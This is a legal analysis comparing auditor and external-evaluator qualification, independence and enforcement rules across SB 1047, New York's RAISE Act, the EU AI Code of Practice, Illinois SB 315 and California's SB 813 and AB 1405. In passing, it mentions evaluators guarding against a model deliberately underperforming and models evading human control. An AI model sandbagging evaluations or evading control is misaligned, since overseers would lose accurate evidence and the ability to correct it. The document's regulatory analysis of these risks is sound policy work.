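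The two definitions create a problem if all providers adopt the most advanced method in existence. That method would become best practice, so it could no longer go "beyond best practice". Taken literally, the definitions would then mean that nothing is state of the art, or that providers have to invent something better. The Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of their safety purpose supports the sensible reading that a method does not become inadequate just because everyone has adopted it.

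For external evaluation before release, the stricter term does most of the work. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators to conduct evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which brings in the appendix's rules on method:

- Appendix 3.1 requires high scientific and technical rigour. The results must be accurate in the test setting, a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others.
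- Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning technical work to draw out everything a model can do. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.
- Appendix 3.3 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques for checking whether safeguards work, including when someone tries to defeat them.

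A signatory therefore can't excuse an external evaluator's weak elicitation by saying that its competitors accept the same method. Samwald and colleagues also give examples of rigour, such as using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data. They suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. None of the American texts describes an assessor's work in this detail.

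Appendix 3 does not contain the phrase "best practice", but it does use the word "appropriate", and the glossary lets a signatory do what is appropriate "whether through best practices", the state of the art or something more innovative. For example, external evaluators must have "appropriate" information security protocols. A signatory could argue that this means the security practices accepted among providers, which a small evaluator might struggle to afford. The evaluator could reply that it needs only what is necessary for the particular evaluation.

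Neither term determines whether an evaluator is independent or has "significant domain expertise", and neither sets a method for a firm that provides external assurance under Measure 8.1. Appendix 3 covers the evaluations in a full risk assessment, so by its wording it does not govern the testers who receive free access after release under Measure 3.5.

A signatory makes the first judgement about what its peers accept, but the AI Office can check how it has used these terms. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of their justification for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art process or more innovative process, and give it to the Office on request.

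### The dispute over open wording

The case for a phrase such as "best practices" is that its meaning can change as the field does. If a legislature had prescribed a particular test in 2024, auditors might have had to keep using it after newer models made it useless. Open wording also lets auditors develop methods through their work. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group that supported AB 1405, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would help to "document and advance industry best practices". The Assembly privacy committee argued that the bill would let California lead in developing such practices.

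Business groups thought standards should come before a registry. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the July 2025 hearing, reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. At the time, the bill still referred to "generally accepted industry best practices". She warned that a registry without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and "breed distrust". The committee advanced the bill by 11 votes to 2.

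The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, made a similar argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It objected that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards for audits and a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. In response to an earlier letter with the same complaint, the Assembly privacy committee pointed to existing firms such as Holistic AI and Babl, and to certificates from bodies such as the Institute of Internal Auditors.

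That answer only partly meets the objection, because the committee showed that AI auditors existed but not that they agreed on a method. It also attributed the growth of AI auditing firms largely to a 2021 New York City law on hiring software. Experience auditing hiring software is of limited use for checking whether a developer followed its procedures on biological weapons.

But the Chamber opposed the registry as drafted, and the Business Software Alliance preferred impact assessments to mandatory outside audits of private companies' systems. Neither group was asking for stricter wording. The alliance still opposed the bill after the July amendments, in its August 2025 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. If legislators had waited for settled standards before creating any demand for audits, auditors would have had little reason to write those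 standards.

An auditor that signed a report without opening the developer's records would fail under any profession's standards, so the critics' argument goes too far if taken to mean that no auditor can breach best practices until someone establishes them. Less obvious failures would be harder to prove. If an auditor relied on interviews and never checked a test result, the Attorney General would need expert witnesses to show that competent auditors do more, and the auditor could call its own experts from a field where interviews are normal. Without an agreed profession to compare it with, a mediocre auditor would have a good chance of winning.

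The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a middle position in a 2024 report, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted at length. It recommended that auditors follow consensus standards "where possible". Where such standards do not yet exist, it wanted auditors to "show their work" and disclose their choices of method so that others could evaluate them. The methodology section of an Illinois audit report comes close to this, because the auditor may choose its own approach but has to disclose enough for a critic to object.

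### Attempts to write an audit standard

In the same report, the agency recommended that government work with interested groups on basic guidelines for what an AI audit covers and how auditors conduct it. It thought some guidelines would be general and others specific to one danger, and noted that NIST and others were already working on standards.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for managing AI. It covers how those bodies conduct audits and the competence of their staff, so it is closer to an audit standard than most documents on AI safety. But those audits cover an organisation's general management of AI, and a certificate would not show that a developer had kept its promises about catastrophic risk.

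In 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from liability. By June 2026, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was considering a version about a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The signed law provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

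A commission that wrote safety standards would have helped auditors only in part. Safety standards set out what a developer should do, such as how often to test a model, while audit standards set out how an auditor checks whether the developer did it, including how many tests to examine and what evidence to accept. A state could have detailed safety standards and still leave auditors to rely on "best practices" for how to carry out an audit.

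If Illinois designates a federal text that developers may follow instead of SB 315, and that text has detailed audit rules, those rules could supply the detail that the Illinois phrase leaves out. The state's emergency management agency must also report every year on developments relevant to the Act and recommend any changes. Its first report is due by 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins, so the agency will have at most one round of audits from which to judge how auditors interpret the phrase.

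## Expertise requirements: what an assessor must know and have

An auditor can have no ties to the developer and follow its profession's methods carefully, yet fail to notice that a test for biological weapons risk was worthless. A competence requirement should exclude such an auditor. Illinois and the EU Code have one, but SB 1047's audit clause did not.

The enrolled SB 1047 was more specific about the people who would have approved the audit rules than about the auditors. It reserved five of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models for experts: one in AI safety, one in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and two academics in AI. Two more seats were for members of the open-source community and the AI industry. The Senate Rules Committee could have given the last two to anyone without a conflict of interest. The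 auditor would have reported on safeguards against the same dangers, but the bill did not require comparable knowledge. A "lead auditor" had to sign the report, and the audit firm could have chosen anyone for that role.

SB 1047 might still have required some competence indirectly. Professional codes usually prohibit auditors from accepting work they lack the skill to do, so "best practices for auditors" arguably included that rule. The bill also required the Government Operations Agency to write rules to ensure the "effectiveness" of audits. Those rules could have covered auditors' qualifications, or only matters such as sampling and the content of reports.

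New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, set no competence requirement for auditors either, and it gave no agency the power to add one. The amended Act and California's SB 53, as enacted, have no audit clause.

### The three conditions in the EU Code

The EU Code has the most detailed qualification requirements, although they apply to people who test models, not to compliance auditors. Under Appendix 3.5, an external evaluator is adequately qualified only if it meets conditions on expertise, information security and confidentiality.

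Under the Code, the evaluator must have "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". A virologist who has never tested a model would not qualify alone, and neither would an experienced model tester who knows no biology. They could presumably qualify as a team, since the Code expects evaluation teams to combine both kinds of knowledge.

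The words "for the systemic risk" mean that an evaluator qualifies separately for each risk. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Few organisations understand both pathogens and attacks on power grids, so a signatory may need several external evaluators for one model.

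A signatory can check a biologist's or security researcher's degrees and career. Expertise in loss of control is harder to recognise because the subject is much younger. Many of the people who study it are AI researchers, so domain expertise in it overlaps heavily with skill at testing models.

Under the security condition, the evaluator must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place", so a promise to improve security later would not be enough. The evaluator does not necessarily need a secure building, because protocols are rules and practices for handling information.

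The appropriate level of security depends on what the evaluator can access. Under Appendix 3.4, this may include the model's internal activations and its chains-of-thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering). The signatory must consider the security risks of such access and take its own measures against them, in addition to the evaluator's. The Code also requires background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to a model's unreleased parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. Appendix 3.5 leaves that rule in force, so an evaluator with very deep access may need to have its staff vetted.

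The confidentiality condition requires evaluators to have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, but only "if they need access to such information". An evaluator that tests a model through its ordinary interface and never sees confidential information doesn't need an agreement. Any evaluator can meet the condition by signing one, so it is easier to satisfy than the requirement for domain expertise, which takes years to acquire.

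### Whether the indicative qualifications bind external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 does not specify how much domain expertise is "significant". Appendix 3.4, on evaluation teams, gives a better idea of what the drafters had in mind. It lists "indicative qualifications", any one of which may show technical expertise or knowledge of the risk:

- a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
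- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is also peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a field with transferable knowledge

The list does not favour academics. A self-taught security researcher with three years of relevant work meets it as well as a professor does.

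It is unclear whether the list applies to external evaluators. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes Appendix 3.4, and Appendix 3.4 refers to the teams conducting evaluations without limiting them to the signatory's own staff. Appendix 3.4 also allows a signatory that engages external evaluators to rely on their assurances of adequate staffing, a provision that would be pointless if all of Appendix 3.4 concerned only internal teams.

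But Appendix 3.5 has its own definition of adequate qualification, and lawyers usually prefer a specific rule to a general one. Measure 7.3, which covers the contents of the Model Report, links Appendix 3.4 to "internal model evaluation teams" and Appendix 3.5 to external evaluators. This suggests that the drafters wrote the list mainly for in-house teams.

The answer matters less because the list is only indicative, even for internal teams. The binding requirement is that a team combine technical expertise with relevant knowledge of the risk. A signatory could use people with none of the listed credentials if it could show they had that knowledge in some other way. For external evaluators, meeting an item on the list is best treated as evidence of "significant domain expertise". The AI Office would find it hard to fault an evaluator whose staff met one of the items and had tested models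 before.

However, the list can't replace the experience requirement in Appendix 3.5. Someone who has just finished a PhD on influenza meets one of the items but may never have evaluated a model. The sentence on assurances lets a signatory accept an evaluator's word that it has enough staff, but it doesn't cover claims about domain expertise.

The Code's other outside assessors face looser requirements. Under Measure 3.5, signatories set their own criteria for choosing the evaluators who get access after release, and these criteria may differ for the released model, its chains-of-thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory could let a graduate student test the released model but restrict the version with the fewest safeguards to specialists. Appendix 4.5 requires signatories to use external security reviewers when their internal expertise is inadequate, but sets no qualifications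 for those reviewers. A signatory that lacks this expertise may also struggle to judge whether a reviewer has it.

### "Demonstrated competence" in Illinois and disclosure in California

The Illinois bill's audit clause initially had no competence test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, required only that audits be "consistent with best practices". Eight days later, according to LegiScan, she filed a second amendment. It contains the competence test in the words that became law.

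The enacted clause requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including "experience employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The firm therefore doesn't need any partner or permanent employee with that expertise.

Two law firms describe a stricter test. Levi and colleagues say the auditor itself must have technical expertise, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "demonstrated competence in frontier model safety". Latham & Watkins keep the wording about employing or contracting with experts. An accounting firm that relied on either stricter summary might wrongly conclude that it could not bid.

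Under the enacted wording, an accounting firm could use its own staff to plan the audit, sample release records and interview managers. It could pay outside specialists to answer technical questions, such as whether a test result supports the developer's claim about its model. An accountant with no background in AI could sign the report as lead auditor. This division of labour is reasonable, since few firms are likely to have both audit and AI expertise in-house by 2028.

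The arrangement has a weakness, because the lead auditor, an accountant, has to decide which technical problems matter. Suppose a specialist reports that the developer tested a model for hacking ability without giving it any software tools. The accountant must decide whether this was a "material deviation" from the developer's framework, and may have only the specialist's opinion to go on. If two specialists disagree, the accountant can't settle the question by looking at the records.

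Read literally, the clause might permit even less expertise. A firm that engaged safety specialists for another client in 2026 has "experience" of contracting with them, even if it brings none to the Illinois audit. The better reading is that "competence to perform the audit" requires someone working on the audit who can answer its technical questions. But the Illinois General Assembly set no minimum number of specialists or hours, so a firm could consult one specialist for an afternoon. The personnel list and methodology section in the audit report would help readers notice if the only specialist had played a small part.

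The emphasis on experience is awkward for new firms. A firm that opens in late 2027 and signs its first contract with a specialist in the same month has hardly any experience of contracting with specialists, however good that specialist is. It would have to argue that a recent contract is enough experience.

Illinois also does not require assessors to have expertise in the particular risks they assess. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert-level help with weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A specialist in preventing users from bypassing a model's safeguards has technical expertise in the safety of frontier models but may know nothing about pathogens. Under the EU Code, that person could evaluate biological risk only with help from someone who knows about pathogens.

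Subcontracting can also create conflicts of interest, because a specialist may have learned how frontier models behave by working for the developer and may still own shares in it. It is unclear whether the Illinois ban on financial interests would cover a subcontractor's shares, as it is for a partner's.

California's AB 1405, as enacted, imposes a general duty of competence on auditors and requires them to disclose their qualifications. Developers can use the disclosures to compare auditors, but the disclosure requirement does not set a minimum qualification. If an auditor truthfully disclosed that it had never examined a frontier model, a regulator who wanted to stop it from auditing one would have to rely on the general duty.

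### An accounting firm and an evaluation non-profit

Two hypothetical candidates show how the tests differ. The first is an accounting firm with long experience of checking companies' internal controls but none of examining AI. Its subcontractors are a microbiologist with a PhD who has never tested a model and an engineer who has spent four years testing models for hacking ability.

The second candidate is a non-profit with five employees. Researchers elsewhere use its published methods for testing whether models can hack computers or escape human control. It has never carried out a compliance audit and has no secure facility. Neither candidate has any financial or other tie to the developer.

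| Text and version | Accounting firm with two specialists | Five-person non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | Eligible, even without the specialists | Eligible if it can follow best practices for auditors |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | Eligible, even without the specialists | Probably eligible, with the same doubt about audit practice |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Possibly qualified for cyberattacks and biological risk | Qualified for cyberattacks and loss of control if its security is adequate |
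| SB 315, enacted | Probably qualified | Doubtful without someone experienced in audits |
| AB 1405, enacted | Probably competent if the specialists do the technical work | Competence in checking internal controls is doubtful |

Under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the accounting firm's eligibility does not depend on the specialists. The firm could save money by leaving them out, and a developer that wanted a cheap audit might prefer that. The non-profit would have to learn how auditors gather evidence and report on controls, but neither bill would have required it to show previous audit work.

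Under the EU Code, the advantage shifts from the accounting firm to the engineer. The firm's years of checking controls do not count as experience in conducting model evaluations, so the firm depends entirely on its subcontractors. The engineer can probably meet the expertise condition for cyberattacks without help. For biological risk, the microbiologist would supply the domain expertise and the engineer the testing experience. The Code does not specify whether a firm can count its subcontractors' expertise as its own. Even if it can, the signatory might reasonably ask why it should not hire the two specialists directly.

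The non-profit's published methods are on the list in Appendix 3.4, and it has experience using them. Nothing in its record qualifies it to evaluate biological risk, so the signatory would need another evaluator for that. Lacking a secure facility does not automatically disqualify the non-profit, because the condition refers to protocols. If the test required only access through an interface, encrypted storage and strict rules on who saw the results might be enough. Those measures would probably not be enough for work with a model's unreleased parameters.

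In Illinois, the accounting firm is the safer choice. It knows how to assess internal controls, which the audit report must cover in detail, and it has contracted with people who understand frontier models. A developer could still worry because these are the firm's first such contracts. The non-profit clearly employs technical experts, but it has not "demonstrated" that it can perform a compliance audit. It could improve its position by hiring an experienced auditor, though the clause does not expressly let an evaluation group contract for audit skills, as it lets an accounting firm contract for technical ones.

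The obvious solution is for the accounting firm to hire the non-profit as a subcontractor. Together they would have a strong claim to meet the Illinois test, and the non-profit would gain audit experience that it could cite when bidding alone. But the accounting firm would remain in charge and could decide how much of the non-profit's criticism to include in the report.

### Security conditions and the exclusion of critics

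The non-profit's lack of a secure facility raises the question of whether security conditions test an assessor's fitness or give developers an excuse to avoid critics. The conditions have a good safety argument behind them. Criminals would value a model version with few safeguards, and notes on which prompts produced dangerous instructions could be almost as harmful, so an evaluator that can't protect this material may itself create a danger. The same concern applies to an Illinois auditor, who may read the unredacted account of how a developer protects its model from theft.

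But an assessor with good security may still be unable to tell a sound test from a poor one. The signatory makes the first judgement about what is "appropriate", so it could demand an expensive secure facility from a group that had embarrassed it and accept looser arrangements from a friendlier firm. It could also draft a confidentiality agreement broad enough to cover the test results, knowing that an organisation committed to publishing its work would refuse to sign. Because the Code excuses signatories that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to appoint one, excessive demands might let a signatory avoid external evaluation.

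The Code limits the confidentiality condition to commercially confidential information that the evaluator needs. When external evaluators' reports go into the Model Report, Measure 7.4 lets the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings, without overriding existing confidentiality obligations. An evaluator should therefore settle its right to publish before signing anything.

Evaluators who receive free access after release have stronger protection. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must not retaliate legally or technically against them for testing a model or publishing findings, provided they follow rules such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. A signatory's disclosure procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings. Appendix 3.5 has no such protections for evaluators who test a model before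 release, when criticism could harm the developer more.

One test of a security demand is whether the developer would accept another way to protect the same information. Measure 3.5 mentions testing on a signatory's premises and on hardware it provides. If a signatory could offer the non-profit either option before release but rejects the non-profit for lacking a secure facility, security is probably not the real objection.

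Illinois does not make security a qualification for auditors. A developer can insist that the auditor review documents at the developer's premises, which helps small auditors because they can work there without building their own secure facility.

The limits a developer may place on note-taking and copying could make the audit worse, because auditors normally keep records of the evidence behind their conclusions. Under strict limits, even a competent auditor could be unable to document its findings. Legislators evidently expected auditors to keep some records, since the Act's public-records exemption covers auditors' "work papers" and notes that reach the state. An auditor could also argue that it can't follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without such records.

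## Who decides whether an assessor qualifies

In most of these texts, the developer first decides whether an assessor qualifies, by hiring it. A public authority may disagree, usually after the assessor has finished its work. Only California's two laws of September 2026 give a state agency a role before an assessor's first engagement, and AB 1405 does not require that agency to judge whether the assessor is competent.

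| Text and version | Who picks the assessor | State role beforehand | Sanction on the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | Developer | Rules for audits, but no approval of auditors | Civil penalty |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Signatory | None | None |
| SB 315, enacted | Developer | None apparent | None apparent |
| SB 813, enacted | Any company that wants an IVO | Designation of IVOs | Suspension or loss of designation |
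| AB 1405, enacted | Any company that wants an audit | Registration | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, also let the developer choose its auditor, and no agency had a role in the choice. Starting in 2029, the pending bill S10373 would allow developers to hire only verifiers that a state office had accredited.

### Choosing and checking an auditor under SB 1047

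SB 1047 would not have required a developer to tell California which auditor it planned to hire. The Attorney General would have learned the auditor's identity from the redacted audit report, which the lead auditor would have had to sign, and perhaps from the developer's annual statement of compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign that statement and give contact details for any third parties the developer had relied on to validate compliance. The Attorney General could then have asked for the unredacted report.

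SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency's binding rules to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of auditing. The Board of Frontier Models would have approved the rules, but neither body had express power to approve individual auditors. The agency could probably have set eligibility conditions, since it is hard to regulate the independence of audits without regulating who performs them. The wording gave less support for a full licensing scheme, although courts would have had to construe the bill liberally.

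If a developer had chosen an unsuitable auditor, the Attorney General could have sued, but the developer would often have had little money at stake. SB 1047's large penalties for developers applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million if that computing power cost $100 million. Hiring an auditor with a conflict of interest would rarely cause such harm by itself. In other cases, the Attorney General could have sought a court order, damages or legal fees, but the bill set no civil penalty for the developer. A court would most likely have ordered the developer to pay for a second audit.

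Auditors also faced penalties. The penalty clause contained mistakes, but the intended maximums were apparently $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The clause on following the agency's rules also contained mistakes.

### Drafting errors in SB 1047's auditor provisions

Section 22603(e)(2) mistakenly cites subdivision (d) of Section 11547.6, which covers computing thresholds, instead of subdivision (e), where the audit rules are.

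An auditor that broke a real audit rule could have cited the faulty reference in its defence, but would probably have lost. The rules in subdivision (e) are written to bind audits under Section 22603(e), so they did not depend on that reference.

The second wrong reference is in the penalty clause, Section 22606(a)(3). It penalises an auditor for violating paragraph (6) of the audit subdivision without requiring the Attorney General to show intent or recklessness, as it does for every other paragraph. But paragraph (6) requires the *developer* to publish a redacted report and send it to the Attorney General. The drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which bans misrepresentations by auditors.

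On a literal reading, an auditor might have faced a penalty because its client failed to publish the report. A court would have been reluctant to accept that reading, since paragraph (6) places no duty on the auditor. The error would also have made little difference to dishonest auditors, because paragraph (7) prohibits only material misrepresentations made "knowingly", and someone who knowingly misleads readers has usually acted intentionally as well. It might have helped an auditor who admitted the falsehood but claimed not to know that the law prohibited it.

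A third flaw is that the $50,000 limit applies to "a first violation of Section 22604", which sets duties for operators of large computing clusters. An auditor cannot violate that section by auditing badly, so an auditor could have argued that the clause set no amount for an auditor's first violation. The Attorney General could have replied that only the $10 million total applied. A court would most likely have applied the $50,000 limit, because the clause plainly groups auditors with cluster operators.

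Both wrong references point one place too early, to (d) instead of (e) and to (6) instead of (7), which suggests that someone inserted a provision late in the drafting and did not renumber the references. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to resolve the errors, but a legislature that copied the bill's auditor penalties would need to correct them.

### How a signatory explains its choice under the EU Code

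A signatory to the EU Code also chooses its own evaluator, but Measure 7.4 requires its Model Report to explain the choice "based on the qualification criteria". The Code does not require signatories to name the candidates they rejected, so the AI Office can see why the chosen evaluator qualified but cannot tell whether the signatory rejected a better-qualified critic.

The signatory normally gives the Model Report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The Code therefore gives the Office no chance to veto an evaluator before the evaluator starts work, and often none before release. A signatory can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the signatory must provide an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model, including whether and how external evaluators influenced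 the decision. The interim report need not explain why the signatory chose those evaluators, so the Office might receive that explanation three weeks after the model's release.

Other parts of the Model Report help the Office check the explanation. Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe the access and resources the evaluator received, or to arrange for the evaluator to send this information directly to the Office. For example, a signatory might describe an evaluator as a leading specialist in cyberattacks, when the evaluator's own account shows that it had two days and a version of the model that refused most requests. Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Its staff could use these samples to judge the quality of the tests, regardless of the testers' credentials.

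For its most capable models, a signatory must generally update the report, including the material on external evaluators, at least every six months. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Code does not require the summary to name the evaluator or explain why the signatory chose it.

By contrast, evaluators seeking free access after release apply to the signatory, which judges their applications against criteria that Measure 3.5 requires it to publish. A rejected applicant can compare its record with those criteria and complain publicly if the decision does not fit them. However, the Code gives applicants no right to reasons or to an appeal, and it does not require signatories to report rejections to the AI Office. A signatory could also publish criteria so general that almost any rejection would fit them.

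### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Code gives the Office no power to approve or reject an evaluator, so any enforcement would have to be based on the Act.

The Code would supply some of the evidence on whether an assessor qualifies. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and give the Office this information on request. Those decisions could include hiring a particular evaluator.

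A poor choice of evaluator would mainly be evidence that the provider had failed its Article 55 duty to evaluate its model properly. The Code places no duties on the evaluator, so if an evaluator lied about its qualifications, the provider would have to pursue it under their contract.

### Enforcement against the developer in Illinois

Under Illinois's SB 315, a large frontier developer will choose an auditor every year from 2028, and no official has to approve the choice. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes requirements for the auditor's independence and experience, but no procedure for approving, registering or penalising auditors, and the law does not appear to contain one. Developers, by contrast, must file a current disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a fee before they operate in Illinois.

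Officials can begin to question an auditor's fitness after the audit, when the developer sends a redacted report to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency and publishes a redacted copy with a summary of the findings. Those documents should show who worked on the audit, how they did it and what conflicts they disclosed. According to DLA Piper, however, no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The Attorney General might need a formal investigation or a lawsuit to obtain it. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General obtain the unredacted report on request.

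If the auditor was not qualified, the developer risks a civil penalty, which gives developers a reason to check an auditor's credentials. The auditor itself risks little under the Act. An audit firm that certified a false report might face a fraud claim or lose clients, and a licensed accountant could also be disciplined by the profession. A specialist evaluation company with no licence would risk only the fraud claim and the loss of clients.

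Because the check comes late, an audit by an unqualified auditor may also be hard to redo. Suppose an auditor finishes in December 2028 and the Attorney General concludes in mid-2029 that it lacked the required experience. By then the developer may have released several new models and rewritten its framework. A second auditor could still examine the old records, but it could not observe how the company's controls worked in 2028. Approving auditors in advance would avoid this problem, but the state would need an office that could judge auditors before most of them had audited anything.

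### Designation of IVOs under SB 813

SB 813 assigns that kind of judgement to California's Government Operations Agency. Under the signed text, as reproduced on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site, an applicant for designation as an independent verification organization must submit its qualifications, its proposed metrics and methods, and enough documentation for the agency to verify its claims. The agency then applies criteria it has developed. It must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risks and explain its methods, whether it has staff with sufficient technical expertise, and how it handles conflicts of interest and stays independent.

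The agency must have the application requirements and criteria ready by 1 January 2028. The governor approved the law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), so the agency has less than 16 months to write the requirements and criteria. SB 813 sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, so an applicant might wait well into 2028 or beyond for a decision.

The agency must convene working groups to advise on the criteria, including engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers' advice is useful because they know which tests are informative and which a company could easily pass. But they also have an interest in criteria that favour assessors their employers already like. Including engineers from rival companies makes it less likely that one company will shape the rules to suit itself, though all of the companies may still prefer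 lenient assessors.

SB 813 also leaves some doubt about who can apply. It defines an IVO as a type of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as someone who conducts a "covered audit". It does not define "covered audit", but it defines "covered AI audit" as a compliance audit. A group that only tests models therefore seems not to be an AI auditor, and so could not become an IVO. But under another provision, an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register. That provision makes sense only if groups that specialise in testing can qualify, and the agency will probably read the law that way.

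Before designation becomes available, the agency must also develop procedures for withdrawing it. They must allow it to consider six kinds of failing:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
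- lapses in cybersecurity

An earlier version of the bill required bodies to renew their designation every three years. The signed law sets no term, so a designation apparently continues unless the agency suspends or ends it. The agency will learn of changes mainly from the report each IVO must submit annually, which must disclose changes in governance or funding that bear on independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. If a developer became an IVO's largest funder a month after a report, the agency might not hear about it for nearly a year.

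### The auditor registry under AB 1405

AB 1405 covers far more auditors than SB 813 but subjects them to less scrutiny. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Applicants must give their contact details, a description of up to 500 words, any certifications they hold, the Californian laws under which they conduct audits and their standard operating procedure. The agency charges an annual fee, issues a registration number and publishes the information.

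The California law does not expressly require the agency to test whether an applicant is competent or independent before registering it. It does require registered auditors to assign people who together have the necessary knowledge and skill, but that duty applies once they conduct an audit. An applicant with no certifications can leave that entry blank and still receive a registration number. It must then display the number on its advertising, where a customer could easily mistake it for a licence. The agency's website will state that registration is not an endorsement, but the law does not require the advertising to say so.

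In a letter opposing AB 1405, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted in July 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called for auditors who have "appropriate certification" and face reputational and legal consequences for misconduct. The registry provides the consequences but not the certification. The agency may adopt regulations and further professional standards, so it could later add something like an entry test, but the law does not require it to.

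Enforcement begins with a complaint, which anyone can file against a registered auditor through the agency's website. The law protects the auditor's employees from retaliation if they file one. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it may remove the auditor from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority, after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Registered auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least 10 years, so investigators should be able to reconstruct an old audit.

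Removal from the register is a serious sanction for a firm that depends on such audits for income, since it can no longer sell them lawfully, but it has no effect on someone who never registered. AB 1405 bans unregistered audits but sets no fine for them, so the state would have to rely on its general powers to enforce the ban.

The process is different for licensed accountants. If the agency determines that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The wording is circular because this provision applies only after the agency has determined that a violation occurred, yet the agency's power to investigate complaints excludes cases under the provision. The agency will probably pass on any credible complaint. The Board knows how to examine an audit file, but it may need outside help to judge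 whether an accountant misunderstood a test for biological weapons risk.

### Whether California's rules reach audits under other laws

No California law requires large frontier developers to be audited. A 2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits and sent the auditors' findings to the Attorney General, but legislators removed the clause, and with it any basis in SB 53 for sanctioning those auditors. AB 1405 can still apply to frontier developers because its definition of a covered AI audit includes voluntary ones. An earlier draft of AB 1405 covered only audits required by state statute, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, so its registry would have had no frontier audits to cover.

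It is less clear whether an auditor working under Illinois's SB 315 must register in California. A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls necessary "for compliance with state law". In a Californian statute, "state law" most naturally means Californian law, and the registration form asks only for Californian laws. On that reading, an audit solely of compliance with the Illinois Act would fall outside the registry, even if the auditor and the developer were both in San Francisco.

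The two states' duties overlap, however. SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow a frontier AI framework, and many will probably use one document for both states. An auditor who checks whether a company has followed that document for Illinois is also examining controls the company needs to comply with SB 53. If the developer asks for an opinion on both laws, registration seems necessary. If the engagement letter refers only to Illinois, the auditor has a good argument that registration is unnecessary, though a cautious firm might pay the fee anyway.

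AB 1405 also contains an exception for existing audit laws. The bill must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit that another statute requires, if that statute became operative before the bill's "effective dates". The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, after AB 1405 takes effect (1 January 2027 for an ordinary Californian statute passed in 2026) but before its registration duty begins in 2029. The plural "dates" gives Illinois auditors some support for arguing that the later date applies. It is also uncertain whether "any other statute" includes the statutes of other states.

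SB 813 does not raise this difficulty, because an auditor does not need IVO status to work under any other law. The agency must try to avoid duplication, including by accepting audits that a company obtained for substantially similar requirements, so an Illinois report might save a developer some work in California. Neither Californian law applies to an external evaluator's tests under the EU Code, which are not audits of compliance with state law.

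### The Gujarat trial and who pays the auditor

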